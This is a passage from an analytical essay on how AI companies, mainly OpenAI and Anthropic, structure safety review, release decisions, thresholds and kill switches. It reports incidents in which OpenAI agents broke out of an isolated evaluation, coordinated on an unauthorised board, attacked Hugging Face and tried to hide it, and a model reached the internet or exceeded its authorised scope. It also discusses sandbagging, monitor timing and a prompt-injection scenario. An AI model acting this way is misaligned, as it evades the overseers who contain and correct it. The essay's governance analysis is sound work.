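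TNW's main criticism was that no single team now had a complete view. It also wrote that people inside the teams shipping the product now made the decisions about dangerous models, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a reporting line that runs through Jain and Glaese.

OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. The article raises the possibility that safety was one of them, but gives no evidence that Altman meant that.

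### Who holds the posts now

The governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 mentions a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness but does not name either. The posts have changed hands as follows.

| Date | Head of Safety Systems | Head of Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Lilian Weng | Aleksander Mądry |
| End of 2024 | Johannes Heidecke | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
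| April 2025 | Johannes Heidecke | No one named |
| May 2026 | Johannes Heidecke | Dylan Scandinaro |
| August 2026 | Saachi Jain | No one named |

Heidecke's job included the preparedness evaluations, which is probably why The Decoder called him the preparedness chief in 2025. The spokesperson's statement in August did not call Jain "interim", but that may have been shorthand rather than a sign of a promotion.

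Leaving the post of Head of Preparedness empty would not in itself breach the framework. The framework gives the holder only the power to propose changes to it, which the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of security, compliance and legal affairs, and other executives can also do. The lawyers then oversee the changes and decide which are necessary. OpenAI has to reassess the framework only once every 12 months, so the title could remain in it for some time after the job no longer existed.

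OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that the head of safety held the meeting at which he lost his job, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

Later that month Mądry returned to OpenAI, which he had left in May. On October 19 he wrote that AI had since entered "a different regime" of progress, according to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist, had asked him to help with questions about the pace of progress and how it should affect the company's strategy. Neither man gave Mądry's formal title, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He may therefore be advising Pachocki on strategy without managing any testers,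 and the announcements did not name him Head of Preparedness again.

His return gives the chief scientist an experienced safety adviser who is outside Jain's chain of command but still within research. The headlines on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between October 7 and November 9 show no other change of leadership. The embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November work for outside organisations (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

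### The Hugging Face attack

The merger wasn't a response to the attack on Hugging Face, because it was public by July 10. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from July 11 to 13, and the company concluded only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. The merger is also unlikely to have caused the attack, since the reporting line had changed only days earlier.

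The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, supposedly isolated from one another. A METR investigation, also from August, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 joined the attack. They also tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). TNW writes that the breakout lasted months, which doesn't match OpenAI's dates. If TNW is right, the breakout began before the merger.

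In either case, OpenAI had probably built most of the containment while Heidecke ran Safety Systems and Scandinaro ran Preparedness. A dedicated head of Preparedness was evidently not enough to prevent the attack. This is only weak evidence against the older structure, because it isn't clear whether Scandinaro's staff had any say over how the company isolated models under test. If they did not, what the company asked them to review mattered more than their place on the organisation chart.

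In September, an OpenAI representative blamed models that had advanced faster than expected and gaps in the company's measures for detecting misalignment, according to Kommersant. This explanation did not involve reporting lines. A critic could answer that noticing such gaps early was Preparedness's job, but by all accounts the team still existed when the attack took place.

### The pauses and the shelved model

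Events after the merger fit the critics' account less well. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and slowed work on Astra, a model whose hacking ability it later rated "Critical". In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Both pauses were costly, and both came after safety had moved under research. TNW wrote that the team most associated with producing such restraint had gone in July, before the first pause.

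OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. The company was under heavy outside pressure: House Democrats had written demanding answers, a British regulator was watching, and Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the law to require AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. That pressure might have led OpenAI to pause regardless of where its reviewers sat in the company. A better test of the structure would be a costly pause when no one outside the company knew of a problem.

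OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room in response to the September failure, in which a research model reached the internet during training. The Israeli newspaper Globes (2026) reports that the monitoring system should have blocked the model automatically but only alerted staff. According to ITHome, Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through shared infrastructure, so each research project doesn't have to build its own off switch. This gives OpenAI a form of separation without moving staff to another department.

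Late in September OpenAI also shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says the company cancelled the model, but OpenAI wrote in November that it was holding the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI still went ahead with GPT‑6.1 Terra, from the same series, and published its safety documentation on October 26.

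GPT‑6.1 Astra is the best evidence in favour of the merged structure. Internal tests found a fault, the results reached people with the power to act on them, and the company shelved a major launch. This one case shows that unfavourable test results could reach decision-makers, but not how often they did. If testers had found a similar fault in another model and kept quiet about it, the public would see an ordinary launch.

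Comparing OpenAI before and after July 2026 can't provide that missing rate either, because other things changed too. The models became more capable, the company tightened its monitoring, and it was preparing for a stock market listing. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left by mid-August, according to TNW. Even if serious incidents became rarer from now on, it would be difficult to tell whether the merger had helped.

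### Robinson's explanation

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years, through several of these arrangements, and his last role was safety transparency lead. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and, according to Globes, led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*. He was not the head of safety, though some headlines called him that. He resigned around the start of October 2026 and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3.

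He blamed the company's culture. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care, and that its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" that it could solve problems as they arose. He mainly criticized iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. Trial and error makes some failures almost certain, and he argued that they become more serious as models become more capable.

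He also cited a warning from Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, that very rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. If that is possible, the company may not get a chance to correct its mistake. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary.

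Robinson saw the launches up close, but he had just quit over the matter, and one person's account can't establish what caused an incident. Leike criticized the culture in similar terms in 2024, and California does so in its lawsuit, ITPro reports. But people who stayed because they think the company is careful enough have less reason to write essays about it.

If Robinson is right, moving reviewers from one department to another won't achieve much by itself. A separate safety unit could be just as confident that every problem has a quick fix, especially if the company hires the unit's staff from the same few laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a different way of thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

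Even so, part of his remedy is structural. He wants AI companies to borrow from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers assume people will make mistakes and add backups so that no single error causes a disaster. A small separate group that repeats the most important tests would be one such backup. OpenAI could create it without undoing the merger, provided the group didn't also report to Glaese.

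## Where Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI place safety review

Anthropic already has a group that resembles the backup Robinson wanted. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for weaknesses in other employees' risk assessments, but the chief executive and one other officer decide how to respond to its criticism. At Google, a forum inside the research division, Google DeepMind, approves new models, and other reviewers check the products that Google builds on them.

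Companies often revise the documents describing these arrangements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, its fifth edition in under five months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, and Google's yearly report on AI responsibility (Google, 2026) explains who approves launches. The entries for Microsoft, Meta and xAI come from February 2025 frameworks, so the companies may have changed these roles since. A dash means that a point is unclear, not that the company refuses to disclose it.

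| Company, source and date | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Whom reviewers report to | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Internal experts | The same experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | — | Whom the officer reports to |
| Google, 2026 report | Google DeepMind, for models | Expert risk reviewers, for products | DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models; other forums for products | — | Who sits on the Launch Review forum |
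| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework*, February 2025 | — | Staff who prepare the case for deployment | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | — | Which executives decide |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | — | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | — | Who belongs to the leadership team |
| xAI, draft risk framework, February 2025 | — | — | — | — | What a "risk owner" can block |

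These are the companies' own descriptions. Outside evidence of how the arrangements work in practice is patchier, and the best of it concerns Anthropic.

### Who challenges the assessment

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff can use. If Anthropic had built Harrier, the company's subject experts would test the model and draft the report. Other employees would then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company would usually ask trusted outsiders to do the same. The draft and the comments would go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They would decide whether the assessment was good enough and whether the plans for Harrier could go ahead. The board would normally receive the report, their decision and the internal comments afterwards.

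The people who test Harrier would therefore also write the case for or against it, so any independent judgement has to come from those who comment on that case. Anthropic (2025) tried this kind of review in a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. One team wrote the report, and Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing team and an outside organisation, METR, reviewed it. Anthropic published both reviews. The writing team did not accept every criticism and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

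That is good evidence that the reviewers could be frank, but they were under little pressure during the pilot. Evidence collection stopped on August 20, 2025, and the report was finished on October 26, when Opus 4 had been on sale for months. Anthropic had also already determined that the model was below the threshold at which its policy would have required such a report. No launch depended on the report, so the reviewers had less to fear from criticising it than if their criticism could have delayed an imminent release.

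The Stress-Testing team seems to have good access to information. When Anthropic removed sensitive passages from its public report on Claude Mythos Preview, it gave the team the missing text. METR received the full report on another model, Claude Opus 4.6, along with a draft of the team's review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It is less clear who appoints the team's leader, sets the team's pay or could move its best people elsewhere. Anthropic published the team's pilot review on its alignment research blog, which suggests but doesn't prove that the team belongs to the research side of the company.

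Outside reviewers have also found a serious weakness in an assessment that had already passed through Anthropic's internal process. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that AI systems might take over AI research and speed it up dramatically. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, and METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. METR objected to the conclusion Anthropic drew from the evidence, but not to how it presented that evidence.

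Answers from 16 researchers are limited evidence of whether a model could do their jobs, though asking them is sensible. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed without making that result surprising. (If 17% of staff disagree, the chance that a random 16 includes none of them is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%.) The respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose plans depended on the answer.

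METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so it published one review of the text it had originally received and another that accounted for the expected changes. It advised readers to use the first review. That seems right for anyone judging Anthropic's internal review, since the original text is what that process had let through.

This weakness may become more important. In February Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Whether a reviewer works for someone who wants to launch Harrier matters little if the model fails a test by a wide margin, but it matters much more if the answer depends on how she interprets a few ambiguous results.

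Some failures don't show up in a report's reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with this access, but Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated of the attackers it worries about.

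A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Investigators would have to search the raw transcripts to find any misuse, so the lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026, which counts in its favour, but it had published the February Risk Report while the filters were still off. A team that tests arguments might accept that a filter is strong enough without checking that it runs everywhere it should. Checking this is closer to internal audit, and it needs people who will look at the traffic as well as the report.

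### Who makes the decision

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so the process above may not happen before a given launch. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the release process that the company described in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. A group called the Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

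If Harrier were much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic would also have to publish a separate risk analysis when it released the model. If only staff could use Harrier, Anthropic would have 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the risks were significantly greater. The next Risk Report would then discuss whether any internal deployment it covers still looked reasonable in hindsight. This is a useful check on past decisions, but Anthropic's engineers could have been using Harrier for weeks by then.

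The Responsible Scaling Officer holds much of the power in this system. Under Version 3.4, the officer still has both decision-making and oversight roles, a combination that Stelling and colleagues questioned in the 2025 edition. The officer also ensures that the policy has enough resources, interprets it when its meaning is unclear, and proposes changes to it with the chief executive.

In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was chief technology officer. Someone in either job would understand the models better than almost anyone, and other executives would find a co-founder hard to ignore. But a chief science officer also has reasons to want the research to continue. The policy doesn't require the RSO to give up other duties or specify who can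 appoint or dismiss them. It gives staff who want to report a breach the choice of at least one executive "who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that some executives might.

Anthropic is much stricter about the independence of outside reviewers than of employees. An organisation that formally reviews a Risk Report can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people doing the review or anyone above them in that organisation. None of these people may have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The company also wants reviewers whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. These rules rest on the same idea as the case for separating safety review from product divisions. The policy has no similar rules for the employees who comment on the report, and hardly any of them could meet them.

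Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, can also ask for one. According to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. Zvi thought it should at least do so next time.

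Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed what the two executives have to decide. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. Under that rule, the main questions were whether Harrier had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. Anthropic now explains whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and it treats many of the old requirements as recommendations for the whole industry.

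Anthropic's reason was that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, and Anthropic has kept the option to pause. It also still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. But it is easier to check whether a filter is working than whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster. The new question leaves more to the judgement of two people, so any pressure on them matters more.

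Under the new version, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, along with the chief executive and the officer, if a comparison with a rival's model plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, if Harrier could help someone make a weapon, Anthropic might argue that releasing it would add little danger because a rival's model already on sale could help just as much.

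Someone still has to judge whether the comparison plays a major role. If the two executives judge this, they also decide whether they need anyone else's permission. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how it would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust. A simple fix would be to let the Stress-Testing team or the Trust decide which procedure applies.

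Later editions made smaller changes to these roles. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust its right to ask for an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewer. Version 3.4, in July, required the company to share the complete Risk Report with at least 200 people, rather than all staff with regular clearance, and allowed it to give the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred is still a lot of readers, and any of them might notice a false claim about their own work, but employees who no longer get the full report might have noticed other errors.

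Microsoft's February 2025 framework left final approval to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme. On paper, they are further from research than a chief science officer, because their main job is to make sure the company follows its own rules. But they could delegate the decision, and a delegate who worked in a product group would have more reason to approve.

### When one division builds the model and another sells it

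Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models, and other parts of Google put them into search, cloud services and office software. Google reviews models and applications separately. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through a common launch system and a central group of expert risk reviewers, and some also go through their own forums.

In some ways, this separates model review from product management better than a new reporting line could. If Harrier were a Google model, the head of the search business would not run the division that approved it. She could complain to the chief executive about a delay, but she could not set the DeepMind reviewers' pay or decide what they tested. The forum is much less separate from research, because the division that trains the model also approves it. DeepMind's managers may also feel pressure from colleagues elsewhere in Google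 who have planned launches around the model.

DeepMind's second review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council, evaluates the division's research, projects and collaborations, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Its relationship to the Launch Review forum is unclear. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair the council. Ibrahim helps run the whole division, so the council combines general management with specialist review.

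King is involved in several parts of the system. She co-wrote the post announcing version 3 of the safety framework, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). She also introduced Google's 2026 responsibility report with Laurie Richardson, Google's vice-president for trust and safety, in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Having a senior person on both the research side and the company side should help the two sets of reviewers talk to each other, but it doesn't show whether either of them could stop a launch that the rest of management wanted.

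ConductAtlas, which paraphrases company policies, says that a DeepMind model needing a safety case can become generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" has approved the case. If that summary is accurate, the body can block a release. But "appropriate" could refer to the Launch Review forum, the council or a more senior group, and the difference matters a great deal. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April 2026 edition an improvement overall but describes its new governance section as thin. It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

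Both sets of reviewers can also miss a danger. Suppose DeepMind tests Harrier as a chatbot and approves it. A product team then connects Harrier to customers' email and lets it browse the web. An attacker could now use a web page to try to trick Harrier into forwarding private messages. The model reviewers never saw the email connection, and the product reviewers, who did, may assume that DeepMind has already tested how easily Harrier can be tricked. If the product reviewers do find the problem, they can restrict the product, but only DeepMind can retrain the model. Google could reduce this risk by approving a model for particular uses and requiring the product team to get approval again before adding another.

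Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem, but across two companies, since OpenAI built the models and Microsoft put them into its own products. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft later said that GPT‑4 went through this process.

In June 2024, however, The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The version used GPT‑4, which had not yet been released. Microsoft at first disputed the claim but later acknowledged it, which makes it stronger evidence than most reports of internal breaches, since those usually rest on a former employee's word.

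The board's right to approve deployments didn't work in this episode, since Microsoft's engineers could evidently give real users access to the model without the board's approval. The companies could have prevented this by making it technically impossible to connect a new model to a public product until the board had released it. They could also have had someone outside both product groups check which models were in use, because the board otherwise depended on the people it was supposed to control to tell it what they were doing.

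The one known breach shows that having members from two companies does not by itself make a joint board independent, though it doesn't show how often the board failed. OpenAI was in a weak position to insist on the rules because Microsoft was its largest investor and supplied its computing power. Google has an advantage here because DeepMind and the product divisions report to the same chief executive, who can order a product team to wait.

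Microsoft also has an Office of Responsible AI, which sets internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. An office of this kind can review every product in the company, whether the model came from Microsoft or from a supplier. It could still fail as the Deployment Safety Board did, by not hearing about a product in time.

### Product teams that review themselves

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams helped review the risk that remained in their own models. A wider group of reviewers joined them "as needed", and a leadership team then asked for more tests, demanded more safeguards or approved the model. The teams' knowledge would be valuable, but if the head of a product team can decide that her model doesn't need the wider group, the people with the most to gain from a launch can keep the review among themselves.

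NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for ordinary product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. But according to NPR, internal documents showed the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

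The plan covered new features in apps such as Instagram, which is very different from deciding whether to release a frontier model. But if a company used the same method for models, the automatic reviewer would have only the information the product team gave it. This would make it less independent than it looks, even though managers couldn't pressure it. If the team working on Harrier described a new tool as a small change, the system might approve it in seconds, and nobody with a different view would have looked at it. A company could guard against this by having people review a random sample of the automatic approvals, preferably people whose pay doesn't depend on how quickly products launch.

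In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This is some evidence that Meta's leaders take unwelcome findings seriously, though it comes from a chief executive who was arguing at the time that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. It also doesn't show who raised the concerns. The delay would reflect well on Meta's structure if reviewers outside the Muse team found the problem, but mostly on the team if it found the problem itself and asked for more time.

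xAI took another approach in its draft framework of February 2025. It planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. An owner makes it harder for a company to let a problem drift because everyone thinks someone else is handling it. But under the three lines model, someone else also has to challenge the owner. If an engineer is responsible for making Harrier safe against misuse by hackers, she is the right person to explain what she has done. She is the wrong person to have the last word on whether it is enough, particularly if her manager has already announced the launch date.

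## Internal controls between a test result and a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on a release. Before that decision, a model goes through the procedure in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Version 2 still appears to be the latest public version, and OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 refers readers to it for the rules on deployment decisions.

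### From a score to a launch decision

Suppose an OpenAI model called Harrier does unusually well on an automated hacking test. OpenAI has already set the score that would suggest a model has reached the High threshold for cyberattacks. The testers use a version of Harrier that almost never refuses a request, and they give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

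The SAG can conclude that Harrier has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is too thin. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, tests by outside organisations or anything else it requests. It also decides whether a model needs this review when that is unclear. A major new feature on an old model can require review, as can a much more capable agent that only OpenAI's staff will use.

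If Harrier has reached High, the staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways Harrier could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes, such as limiting Harrier to vetted customers. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still dealing with the danger. That is sensible for small faults but could discourage the group from recommending a long delay.

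The chief executive or the designated deputy then approves or rejects the recommendation. Under the framework, they can also decide without the SAG, so the group can't block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### When the chief executive overrules the group

The chief executive or the deputy also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, and can reappoint them when their one-year terms end. A member who wants to stay therefore has a reason to remain on good terms with the person whose plans she reviews.

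If the SAG finds Harrier's safeguards inadequate and the chief executive launches it anyway, Version 2 requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning, but doesn't require the chief executive to record why he disagreed. It also gives the SAG no right of appeal to the board. It's unclear whether the SSC's "visibility into processes" includes being told about each rejected recommendation. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a deployment decision, but its list of what it will publish doesn't include the SAG's recommendation.

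The governance framework partly closes this gap by requiring OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. For Harrier, the reasoning might no longer hold if unvetted customers could use the model. OpenAI uses the SAG's advice in preparing this document but can reach a different conclusion.

Anthropic's directors normally see the internal criticism of a Risk Report, but only after the executives have decided. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, lists escalation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for high-risk cases at Anthropic, but it predates the company's 2026 policy rewrite. OpenAI could adopt a stronger version of this control by sending every rejected recommendation to the SSC before launch. The chief executive would still make the decision, but the SSC would see the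 rejected advice in time to reverse him.

### Thresholds set in advance

A company that sets a threshold before it has test results will find it harder to excuse a bad score a week before launch. But tests also have to be able to show in time that the threshold has been reached. OpenAI's framework defines Critical for AI self-improvement in two ways. The first is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The second is an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI could confirm the second only after several months of the acceleration that the threshold is meant to warn about.

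A model may also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the framework, testers should find a method that overcomes it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, but they must first suspect that the model is sandbagging.

In December 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. It wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold based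 on perplexity alone.

The framework also counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the governance framework's definition but not this one.

Astra exposed a different weakness in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. That version requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it doesn't specify any because OpenAI expected to update the framework before a model got that far. Astra reached Critical before the update. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On September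 1, OpenAI designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* and described the safeguards for its release.

To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was certain. It can also argue that it specified the safeguards as it went along, which is arguably all the rule required. But by then the people writing the standard already had the model and knew what it could do and what they stood to lose from a delay. Setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent standards from being written in that position.

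### Written cases and the people who attack them

Most of these decisions rest on a document written to persuade someone else. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument. Writing one forces a team to state its claims clearly enough for others to challenge them. The risk is that the team will gather evidence that supports a launch and not look for evidence against it.

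A written case can also leave unclear how much safety is enough. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If Harrier's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, 100 of every 10,000 will succeed, compared with one if it stops 99.99%. The Safeguards Report could give either figure accurately, and the framework would not settle whether it was good enough.

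OpenAI's training guidelines, published on September 28, 2026, build some opposition into safety review. The safety case for a reinforcement learning run has to cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, that another team member then writes a dissent report to point out weaknesses in the case and give a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Several senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run.

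This gives OpenAI's head of safety more formal power over a training run than the SAG has over a release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

Extra vetoes help more when the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would recognise and veto an unsafe run half the time. If their judgements are independent, at least one will veto it 87.5% of the time. If they all rely on the same document and the same colleagues, they will tend to miss the same things, and the rate will be closer to 50%. At OpenAI the head of safety works within the research organisation that the other two help to lead, so I expect the rate there to be well below 87.5%.

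Under the guidelines, the leaders responsible for a run are also held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incidents. This gives research managers a personal reason to want a sound safety case, but it could also make them slower to call something an incident.

### Exceptions

Any rule strict enough to be effective will sometimes block something harmless, so companies need a way to make exceptions. A useful record of an exception would include the approver's name, the reason and the expiry date.

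Version 2 has one explicit exception. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The announcement is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made one. The others depend largely on OpenAI's assessment of itself and the rival.

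Everyday exceptions can be harder to control because nobody thinks of them as exceptions. A setting turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for its contractors, and an expiry date on that setting would have forced someone to look at it again.

### Stopping a run and starting it again

OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026, lets the company carry out a decision to stop a job. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, every research job gets its own identification number, and a job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws permission, the output soon stops. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, so nobody can get around the control by crashing it. When OpenAI announced the system,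 this refusal on failure applied only to frontier research, with the rest due to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the program around the model may keep running after the model stops producing output. OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results, how often it has used the kill switch, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

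A more basic limit is that a person or a monitoring system must first notice the problem. In the September incident, monitors flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Those 18 minutes are about 30 times the 35 seconds Control Room takes, so OpenAI has much more to gain from faster detection than from a faster switch.

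OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though OpenAI should be able to detect an attack it has spent weeks studying.

Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This helps if the engineer on duty is asleep, but less if she acknowledges the alert to keep the run going and plans to look into it later.

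Restarting paused work is a separate decision, and by then many people want the work to resume. In August, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with paused work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that work on Astra stayed paused until staff had moved it to the more secure setup.

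This is a good condition because it depends on the state of the system, not on a date. By contrast, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. Outsiders can check a fixed delay more easily, but it can end even if no one has corrected any problems.

Conditions for restarting work can only cover known weaknesses. OpenAI's August requirements evidently did not cover the flaw that let a model reach the internet in September. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, a stricter condition that is also easier to verify. It is less clear who confirms that work has met the requirements. If the team that wants to resume does this, that team decides how strictly the requirements are applied.

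### Objections from staff

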